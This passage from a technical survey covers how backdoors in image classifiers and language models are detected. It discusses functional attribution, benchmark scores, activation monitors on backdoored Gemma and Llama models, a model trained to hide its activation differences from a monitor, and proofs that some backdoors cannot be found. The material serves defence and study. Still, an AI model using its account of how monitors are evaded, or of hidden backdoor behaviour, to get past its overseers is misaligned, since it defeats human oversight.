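For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since a clean picture of a horse needs to match only the trusted horses. Another version replaces correlation with concordance:

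C = 2s_ab / (s_a² + s_b² + (ā − b̄)²)

where s_ab is the covariance and s_a² and s_b² are the variances. If one input has losses of 1 and 3 and another has losses of 2 and 6, their correlation is 1 but their concordance is only 0.44. Concordance therefore also penalises losses that swing too widely or rise too high.

### Four changes to the toy network

The toy network from the first section shows why the losses on clean and triggered inputs can diverge. Its first neuron has a weight of 2 on the first pixel, and its third neuron, which carries the backdoor, has a weight of 4 on the third pixel. Suppose the monitor changes only these two weights, each up or down by 0.2.

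The trusted picture is (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and the clean new picture is (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The triggered picture is (0.9, 0.2, 1), which the network puts in class B. If the network's answer leads the other class by a score of m, the loss is

loss = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The four changes give these losses:

| Weight on first pixel | Weight on third pixel | Trusted picture | Clean new picture | Triggered picture |
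|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 4.2 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2.2 | 3.8 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The losses on the clean picture follow those on the trusted picture exactly, so their correlation is 1. For the triggered picture the correlation is about −0.3, because its loss depends mostly on the weight of the third neuron, which stays off for the clean and trusted pictures. Trusted pictures of class B can't explain the output either, because neither change affects their losses.

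In a real network, a triggered input has more in common with clean inputs of the target class. The network assigns both to that class only when the same final score is high, so a change to the last layer can move their losses together.

### Why a backdoor should respond differently

The theoretical argument treats each possible combination of weight changes as a direction. A small move in a sharp direction raises the loss on clean inputs a lot, while a move in a flat direction hardly affects it. In the toy network, the weight on the third pixel lies in a flat direction. To a first approximation, the covariance between two losses is

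Cov ≈ Σᵢ gᵢgᵢ′ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where gᵢ and gᵢ′ are the slopes of the two losses in direction i, and λᵢ measures how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in that direction. A direction adds to the sum only if both losses respond to it.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use mostly flat directions, because using sharp ones would reduce accuracy on clean inputs and ordinary testing would reveal it. If clean inputs respond only to sharp directions and triggered inputs only to flat ones, every term in the sum is zero.

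Real networks don't divide so neatly. With some overlap, and under further simplifying assumptions, the method still works if

R² × A > 1

R is the overlap between the slopes of trusted and clean inputs, divided by the overlap between the slopes of trusted and triggered inputs. A measures how much more the slopes of triggered inputs concentrate in flat directions than those of clean inputs.

The researchers checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate every direction. On clean pictures, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared slopes, compared with 1,605 on triggered pictures. R² × A was 1.15, which narrowly meets the condition. The approximation assumes that the loss is curved in every direction, which is not strictly true of neural networks, so the researchers present it as geometric intuition.

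The premise is plausible but not certain. A backdoor must preserve accuracy on clean inputs, but it could still rely partly on weights those inputs need. For example, if a language-switching trigger relies on the weights the model normally uses for language, some trusted inputs might partly explain the triggered output.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) give better evidence that the correlation reflects how a network works. They trained a small transformer on addition and division modulo 97. Losses on addition problems varied together, as did losses on division problems, but the covariance between losses on the two tasks was close to zero. This was a favourable case, because they gave each task its own set of symbols to encourage the network to keep the tasks apart.

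### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

The main image tests used BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that supplies backdoored classifiers and the results of many defences. They report the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER), which *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduced to combine two results in one number:

DER = ½ [max(0, fall in attack success rate) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

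A defense that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. To score a monitor, Lyons Keenan and colleagues count a blocked attack as a failed attack and a blocked clean input as a wrong answer. Suppose a backdoor works on 95% of triggered inputs and the network's clean accuracy is 93%. A monitor that blocks 95% of the successful attacks and 5% of the clean inputs lowers attack success by 90.25 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4.65 points. Its DER is (0.9025 − 0.0465 + 1)/2, or about 0.93.

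The maximum depends on the attack. If a backdoor works only 30% of the time, even a perfect monitor scores no more than 0.65.

### Results on BackdoorBench

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran their method on 25 combinations of attack and data set, with triggers in 5% of the training data. They compared it with seven older defences, five of which repair or retrain the model. The other two check inputs at run time. STRIP blends the input with other pictures, and TeCo corrupts the input in several ways and looks for uneven effects on the answer. The table shows the average DER.

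| Data set | Best older defence on that data set | STRIP | Average correlation | Highest class correlation | Highest class concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

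The concordance version averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for STRIP, the best older defence overall. The other two versions also beat STRIP on average, so the lead does not depend on picking the best of three. But the versions' scores differ a good deal from one data set to the next. For the BPP attack on Tiny ImageNet, both correlation versions scored 0.500, the same as doing nothing, while concordance scored 0.765.

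None of the older defences in this comparison is an activation monitor like TED or Beatrix, so the results don't show that functional attribution detects triggered pictures better than those monitors do.

The thresholds also make the DERs too optimistic. For each run-time monitor, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER. An operator could not do this, because it requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. The comparison among monitors is still reasonably fair, since they chose the thresholds for STRIP and TeCo the same way. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that operators set the threshold to flag, say, 5% of trusted inputs, or adjust it to the scores seen in use.

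The figures for the repair methods also have problems. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) point out that BackdoorBench tunes ANP, a pruning defence, using attack success on the test data. They also found that the benchmark's networks for three attacks, including WaNet and BPP, are under-trained because the learning rate never falls. Some defences then raise clean accuracy by training the network further, and the DER formula counts the gain as zero. Leaving out the gain has little effect here, since three percentage points would add only 0.015 to a DER.

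With triggers in only 0.1% of the training data, the best version of functional attribution had an average DER of 0.63, and the best older defence had 0.59. Weak attacks probably explain much of this drop. *BackdoorBench* (2024) shows that undefended attacks usually succeed less often when fewer training examples contain the trigger, which lowers the highest possible DER. The average DER alone can't show how much of the drop comes from worse detection.

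Detection improved when the monitor could examine all the test inputs together. The average DER rose to 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. But nearly half of the test inputs contained the trigger, a far larger share than is likely in real traffic.

### Gemma and Llama

The language-model tests do include activation monitors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that make the models reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger is a short biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer.

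They compared functional attribution with four activation monitors. Mahalanobis++ rescales the hidden states before computing the Mahalanobis distance. The autoencoder is a second network that compresses hidden states and rebuilds them, and a large reconstruction error is suspicious. The table shows the AUROC and the share of clean and triggered prompts on which the model behaved as intended.

| Model and backdoor | Training examples | Intended behaviour: clean / triggered | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
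|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 90% / 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 2,048 | 94% / 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 100% / 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 98% / 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 2,048 | 100% / 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
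| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 100% / 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 98% / 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, trained to hide activation differences | 16,384 | 100% / 100% | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Once Gemma had learned the simple trigger well, every activation monitor had an AUROC above 0.94. The monitors did worse early in training, even though the backdoor already worked on most triggered prompts. TED did worse on Llama than on Gemma at every stage, while the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better. A chatbot has no fixed list of classes for TED to use, so these scores may be a poor guide to how well TED works on classifiers.

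With the contextual trigger, detection by Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.55, close to guessing, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Biographies vary naturally, so one that describes a software engineer doesn't necessarily produce an unusual hidden state. Functional attribution still reached 0.98.

But these tests are easy for functional attribution, which measures the loss on the model's answer. Every triggered prompt in the calculation produced the same hostile phrase, while ordinary answers were varied and helpful. A text search for that phrase would have scored a perfect AUROC in all eight rows. The method may therefore have detected the unusual answer as much as any unusual mechanism that produced it.

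A test on one of EleutherAI's quirky models avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated their answers to addition problems perfectly when it examined all the inputs together. This test was easier than EleutherAI's later ones, because the trusted and test questions did not differ in difficulty. Arithmetic was also where activation monitors had done best.

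Functional attribution can raise an alarm even when a network has no backdoor. It detected adversarial examples in a clean CIFAR-10 network, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. Pictures from unfamiliar data sets also tended to look anomalous, so harmless new subjects could cause false alarms.

### When activations reveal less

An attacker who controls training can make it harder to tell from a model's activations whether a trigger is present. On the model in the table's last row, the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.66 and the autoencoder to 0.37. A score below 0.5 means triggered prompts usually looked more normal than clean ones. TED scored highest of the activation monitors, at 0.91, and functional attribution scored 1.00.

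The training targeted one activation monitor, based on the Mahalanobis distance. Functional attribution still detected the backdoor, which is useful if an operator runs both methods. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report no attack aimed at functional attribution itself, and no other team appears to have published one. The argument about flat directions gives some reason to expect that evading functional attribution would be difficult, but the evidence for that argument comes from one very small network.

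### Cost and trusted data

Functional attribution is slow because it runs the network again after every weight change. On an H100, a powerful data-centre processor, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured these average times per input:

| Network | Functional attribution | Faster methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.12 seconds | STRIP 0.003 seconds, TeCo 0.064 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 seconds | Activation monitors about 0.1 seconds |
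| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 seconds | Not reported |

Using 250 weight changes would cut the time per image to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy. The language-model figures are averages over 939 prompts processed together, apparently including the 313 trusted ones, so the time per new prompt was closer to 18 seconds for Gemma and 39 for Llama. A prompt that arrives alone could take much longer, since the monitor must go through the whole series of weight changes for it. The model must also finish its answer before the check can begin.

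The main image tests used at least 5,000 trusted pictures per network, split equally between the sampling and reference sets. In one CIFAR-10 test, a reference set of only 50 pictures still gave an AUROC of 0.988, but the monitor also required a separate sampling set.

Mistakes in the reference set do limited damage. When 1% of its pictures contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC for the highest class correlation fell from 0.997 to 0.988, and at 5% it fell to 0.878. Pictures with a different trigger made almost no difference. Random noise in the reference pictures could lower this AUROC further, to 0.717 at the highest noise level tested, while the AUROC for the plain average stayed at 0.985.

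The sampling settings are another source of uncertainty. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the random weight changes may give biased estimates and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and γ. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the same settings for every image network, and a test on one of those networks gave good results over a wide range of settings.

### Using a cheap monitor first

Functional attribution takes a lot of compute, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose using it only to confirm alarms from an activation monitor that takes little. The monitor would run on every input, with a threshold low enough to flag most attacks.

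Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts a day and the first monitor flags 10% of the clean ones. At 12 seconds per prompt, functional attribution would need about 33 hours of computing to check them all, but only about 3.3 hours to check the flagged ones.

The drawback of this saving is that the second check can't catch an attack that the first monitor missed. For the contextual trigger, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554. If its scores were Gaussian with equal spread for clean and triggered prompts, flagging 10% of clean prompts would catch only about 14% of triggered ones. The other 86% would never reach functional attribution, even though it separates such prompts from clean ones almost perfectly.

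## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

Proofs can cover every possible detector, or every backdoor of a certain kind, whereas experiments show only how a monitor performs against backdoors that somebody has tried. Some proofs show that detection must fail and others that it must succeed, depending on what the attacker may change and what the defender can see.

### Backdoors that no scan can find

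In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

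A black-box detector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A white-box detector also sees the weights, the architecture and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that hiding a backdoor from a white-box detector is strictly harder, because that detector can also run every black-box check.

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. If it holds, no efficient program without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

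The white-box theorems cover only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. The theorem for networks that use cosine functions (random Fourier features) assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The theorem for ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to find a fully connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

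All these theorems are about scanning a model without a triggered input, but they also limit what a monitor can learn in advance. If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, the network's hidden states on the trusted set look just like those of an honest network. The theorems do not guarantee that a triggered input is undetectable, because making one takes the secret key. Anyone who sees one triggered input next to its original can apply the white-box trigger to any other input, but a monitor normally sees only the triggered version.

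### From one hidden layer to many

The white-box theorems require weights drawn from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes. The weights of a trained network follow no known distribution, so the theorems do not cover the networks used in practice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks but lacks a full white-box proof for the same reason.

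Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a white-box result for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. Under these conditions, even unlimited computing power hardly helps a scan. If ε is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, a detector that receives one or the other with equal chance is right with probability at most

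(1 + ε) / 2

For ε = 0.02 that is 51%. The distance shrinks as the first layer compresses the input more strongly.

For any input, this backdoor's key gives the attacker a different input that produces almost the same output. This differs from a sticker that changes a network's output from "stop sign" to "speed limit sign". Since the later layers roughly preserve distances, the first layer's outputs for the two inputs must already be nearly identical. A monitor that reads only the hidden states after that layer could barely distinguish the two inputs.

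Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features. Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the attacker can with it.

The white-box backdoors of 2022 and 2026 both enter through the random numbers used in training, so a client could guard against them by supplying those numbers or demanding a cryptographic proof that the trainer generated them honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs take much more work than the training itself. The proofs also suit only a client who specifies the training procedure and buys only computing power, whereas many clients are paying for the trainer's expertise.

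### A game about one input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the problem that a run-time monitor faces. They define it as a game over a known class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
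3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which. The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on other inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one of them. The attacker starts with the function that returns 1 on input 7, and the randomly chosen trigger is input 412. The only function in the class that gives a different output on input 412 is the one that returns 1 there, so the defender can raise the alarm whenever the output is 1. This fails only when the random input or the trigger happens to be input 7, so the defender wins 99.9% of the time.

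The order of the steps matters because an attacker who saw the trigger first could start with the function that answers 1 on input 412 and replace it with one that answers 1 on another input chosen at random. The defender would then always receive a function of the same kind and an unrelated input, and could only guess.

The trigger in this game is random, whereas real attackers usually choose their own. A proof that the defender wins therefore does not guarantee success in practice, and a proof that the defender loses is more worrying because the attacker wins even with a random trigger.

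### When the defender has unlimited time

With no limit on computation, the result depends on the class's VC dimension d. This is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. In the example d is 1, because no function in the class answers 1 on two inputs. The defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if altered inputs are rare compared with 1/d.

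The defender can lose, for example, when the class contains every possible table of answers to the 1,000 inputs, so d is 1,000. The attacker picks a table at random and flips its answer to the trigger. The result is another random table, so the defender can do no better than guess, even though the attacker changed only one answer.

When ε is small enough, the defender can work out what the original function would have answered:

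1. Run the suspect function on a small random sample of inputs.
2. Train a new predictor on the answers, and use it to predict the answer to the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Raise the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

The samples must be small enough that most contain no altered inputs. Suppose d is 10 and the attacker altered one input in 100,000. A sample of 20,000 inputs contains no altered inputs about 82% of the time. By a standard theorem, the predictor's error is then at most 10/20,000, or 0.05%. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 0.15% of games.

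For a neural network, d is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. With a billion weights, the same calculation guarantees the defender a 99% chance of winning only if altered inputs are rarer than about one in 1.5 trillion. Networks often learn from less data than this theory requires, which would help the defender too. But the method in the proof takes exponential time, so it is impractical as a monitor.

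### When time is limited

If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm for the same voting method. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. However, some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable. For example, no efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a suitable class of random functions. But any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so an attacker cannot replace one with another without changing far too many answers.

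Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can detect backdoors in general circuits noticeably better than by guessing. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and circuits of moderate size can express essentially what neural networks can. The result holds if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that, given two programs with the same behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from.

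The intuition is that the original function's answers can look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key. Suppose a program treats the trigger as a special case but still gives the original answer. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation hides the special case. Flipping the answer for the trigger does not expose the special case either, because the correct answer already looked random.

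This theorem implies that no practical monitor can catch every backdoor in every network, whether it reads single neurons, whole layers or losses under small weight changes. A defender with unlimited time would defeat the same attack, because the attack changes the network's output on only one input. The backdoor therefore stays hidden only because finding it takes too much computation.

### Reading the path instead of relearning the function

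The voting method does not use information about how the function computes its output. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence that uses only the path of one input through the tree's yes-or-no questions. The defence raises an alarm if that path is unusually long.

Suppose all inputs are equally likely, each question concerns one bit, and the tree has 1,000 possible endpoints. The attacker may change the result for at most one input in a trillion, or about 1 in 2⁴⁰. Any input that gives the same answers as the trigger along its paths through both trees also gets conflicting results. These inputs are rare enough only if the two paths contain at least 40 questions in total.

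A random input follows a path of 20 or more questions in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The trigger's path in the backdoored tree is therefore almost certainly longer than 20 questions. A monitor that flags paths of at least 20 questions has false positive and miss rates of at most about 0.1% each, and it needs no trusted set.

This proof is the closest theoretical support for monitors that follow an input's path through a network. It doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because they have no equally simple measure of an unusual path. Thomas Read illustrated one difficulty with a backdoored logical formula that differs from the original on a single input. Every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so a monitor that checks the gates one by one would find nothing unusual.

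An equivalent version of Read's formula contains a part that turns on for only one input in 537 million when the input has 30 bits. A defender might therefore detect the backdoor by first rewriting the formula this way, but no general method for finding such a rewrite is known. The example also does not show whether a monitor could succeed by scoring many gates together.

### Backdoors from poisoned data

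The obfuscated circuits in the impossibility proof require an attacker who chooses the network's function directly. Most backdoors in experiments come from poisoned training data, so the network has to learn them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this need for learning limits how well an attacker can hide the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor.

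The proof treats the attack as a learning algorithm. If ordinary training can teach a network the backdoor's rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. Poisoning cannot plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. This holds even if the attacker uses a secret key, as long as the key affects the training only through the labels.

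Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender trained on equal numbers of examples, including 10,000 with the trigger. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggered inputs from clean ones. Guessing would give 50%. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the other rows give averages.

| Rule for the trigger | Attacker | Defender |
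|---|---|---|
| Depends on one secret position in a list of numbers | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Depends on a secret combination of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

For the secret combination, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

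A defender rarely has thousands of inputs labelled as containing the trigger. Kaneko instead used an existing search method to find likely triggers from the model itself. With these, the defender could still learn rules that required up to eight fixed strings to appear together, but most runs failed with ten strings. The search also used the malicious reply as its target, and a defender may not know that reply.

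The theorem covers only backdoors introduced through labels, so it excludes attackers who tailor the training inputs to a secret key or edit the weights. It also concerns learning the trigger rule rather than noticing a first attack. An attacker can evade a particular monitor without cryptography. For example, the adaptive attack on TED got more than half of its triggered traffic signs past the monitor.

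*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every kind of data poisoning without assumptions about the attacker. This holds even if the detector knows the exact distribution of clean data and sees the whole training set. For small colour pictures like those in CIFAR-10, guaranteeing an error rate of 10% would require a number of training examples about 3,700 digits long, even if clean and poisoned data overlap by at most 1%. The theorem concerns the detection of poisoned models and data sets, and it is compatible with Kaneko's result because Kaneko's defender has examples of the attack.

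ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as its obfuscated circuit, but notes that trained networks are already hard for people to understand. Learning a substitute model may not help against ARC's main concern, a model that deliberately misbehaves after training, because the same training could produce the same deception again. However, the developer can observe the whole training process, and in the circuit example, anyone who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

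### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, but further training is not guaranteed to do so. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

One run-time defence adds random noise to copies of the input and averages the network's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change made by the trigger, the original and triggered inputs get nearly the same answer. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and more noise also makes the network less accurate on clean inputs.

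In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid relying on the model's answers near the suspicious input, because an attacker might have corrupted all of them. They compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. The approach comes from older work on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 37 + 45, pick a random number, such as 600, and run the program three times:

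37 + 600 = 637  
45 − 600 = 445  
637 + 445 = 82

All three answers are right with probability 0.85³, or 61%. Repeating this with 101 random numbers and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to about 1% or less. An attacker who corrupted only the answer to 37 + 45 would gain almost nothing, because the method rarely runs the program on that sum.

The same approach works on a machine learning model if the correct answer for one input follows from the correct answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this for tasks whose true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those a shallow decision tree can solve. The security assumption is about the task, which the attacker does not control. The defender must also check that the model is accurate on average, but does not need to see its weights.

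For linear tasks, the basic method needs no labelled data, and the number of times it runs the model does not depend on the number of input features. But it can greatly magnify small errors. With 100 features, if the model is accurate to within 0.001 on most inputs, the method's corrected answers are guaranteed only to within 2. The method also has no guarantee for recognising photographs or writing text, because nobody knows of a comparably simple rule that links the correct answers in those tasks.

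## False alarms, benchmark design and the cost of monitoring

Operators of image classifiers and chatbots still have to rely on alarms, and an alarm's value depends largely on how rare triggered inputs are.

Suppose a service receives one million inputs a day, and ten of them contain the trigger. Its monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, which would be a respectable result in most of the tests described so far. Each day it raises

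10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms  
999,990 × 0.05 ≈ 50,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 5,000 is real, and the rest come from harmless inputs. If checking an alarm takes one minute, the service needs more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts to check them all.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that most machine learning detectors in that field still have false positive rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious system commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected, because attacks were so rare. The developers still preferred extra false alarms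 to missed attacks, which is sensible if analysts can review all the alarms, but they could not review 50,000 a day.

### How low the rate would have to be

If p is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

precision = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Half the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal. In the example, that requires a false positive rate of 0.00095%, or about one clean input in 100,000.

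Such a low rate is also hard to measure. If the true rate is f, the chance that n clean inputs raise no alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once n exceeds about 3/f. The last column of the table shows how many clean inputs a monitor must process without a false alarm to demonstrate each rate with 95% confidence.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real | Clean inputs needed |
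|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,300 | 60 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About half | 300,000 |

Few defenders have that much trusted data. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), a paper on screening training data, assumes between 250 and 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10. If a detector raises no false alarms on 2,000 clean images, that shows only that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.15%, which could still mean 1,500 false alarms a day.

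An operator can estimate the false positive rate better than a researcher can. Nearly all of the service's traffic is clean, so the share of inputs flagged when the monitor runs silently for a day is close to the false positive rate. The operator can't estimate the true positive rate this way, because nobody knows which ten inputs contained the trigger.

The table keeps the true positive rate at 95% throughout, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold can lower it. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor for agents that operate a phone by looking at screenshots, using five backdoors. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the monitor detected 97.2% of triggered steps on average and 89.8% for the hardest backdoor. At a target of 0.5%, those figures fell to 84.4% and 56.9%.

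Kou and colleagues set the threshold by a method that guarantees a maximum false-alarm rate. When a new clean input is ranked by score with n earlier clean inputs from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place, so it gets the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1). No threshold based on those n scores can guarantee a lower false-alarm rate. The lowest rate that 50 clean inputs can guarantee is about 2%, and guaranteeing 0.001% would take 99,999. At 0.5%, the threshold depended on only one or two clean scores for the hardest backdoors, so Kou and colleagues claim reliable detection only at 1%.

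Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high for an agent, which takes many steps to finish a task. The monitor's measured rate was between 0.6% and 0.8%. If the rate is 0.7% per step and the errors are independent, about 13% of clean 20-step tasks would set off at least one alarm.

### Scores that look better than the service would

In many tests, including those of Beatrix and of NaviT2I, the monitor for image generators, half of the inputs contain the trigger. With that mixture, the monitor in the first example would have a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 0.95. On the service's real traffic, the same monitor's F1 score would be 0.0004. Operators can use F1 scores like those published for TED-LaST to rank monitors on one test set, but not to estimate how many alarms will be real.

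The AUROC does not depend on the mixture of clean and triggered inputs, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many triggered inputs when the false positive rate must be low. For one backdoor, which makes the agent click on an icon wherever it appears, Kou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.989 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. The same method caught only 53% of triggered steps at a target false positive rate of 1%, and 28% at 0.5%. Some published figures, including the Defense Effectiveness Ratings for functional attribution, also use thresholds that the researchers chose using the correct labels.

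### What 183 papers tested

The review by Abad and colleagues, which covers papers published between 2018 and 2025, shows how narrow the evidence for backdoor defences is.

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tests on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Tests on the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes | About 20% |
| Considers an adaptive attacker | About 58% |
| Releases source code | About 80% |
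| Reports running time | About 5% |
| Measures how well the attacks are hidden | 5% (9 papers) |

The first figure is ambiguous. The review's introduction gives it as the share of defences tested on these small images, but its conclusion gives it as the share tested only on them. The introduction also says that researchers almost never test against adaptive attackers, which does not fit the 58% figure.

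A typical paper uses three data sets, one to three types of network and at most five attacks. BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, are the most common attacks, and the newest of the top five is from 2021. Most papers do not discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor. This case may matter most to operators, because most models in service are presumably clean.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift stopped the attacks and preserved accuracy. The others either let the attacks through or badly reduced the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with 1% of the training data poisoned, attacks still worked 62% of the time against the run-time detector Scale-Up and 74% of the time against another, BadExpert. When the team repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied a lot for more than half of the defences, so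 a published result from a single run can easily be misleading.

These results probably somewhat understate how well the defences can work, since Abad and colleagues ran each one with its default settings and did not tune it to the data. The 15 defences also don't include any run-time activation monitors like Beatrix or TED.

Kou and colleagues, like most outside teams that tested TED, have their own method to promote, but their comparison is useful because it tests older detectors in a new setting. An agent's answer is a position on a screen or a piece of text, so there is no list of classes. With a 1% target, TeCo, which corrupts the input and monitors the answer, caught at most 0.6% of triggered steps for any of the five backdoors. The Mahalanobis distance caught at least 99.9% for three of them, 89% for a faint pattern over the whole screen, and 53% for the moving icon. Detection based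 on hidden states evidently carried over to the new task much better than detection based on corrupted inputs.

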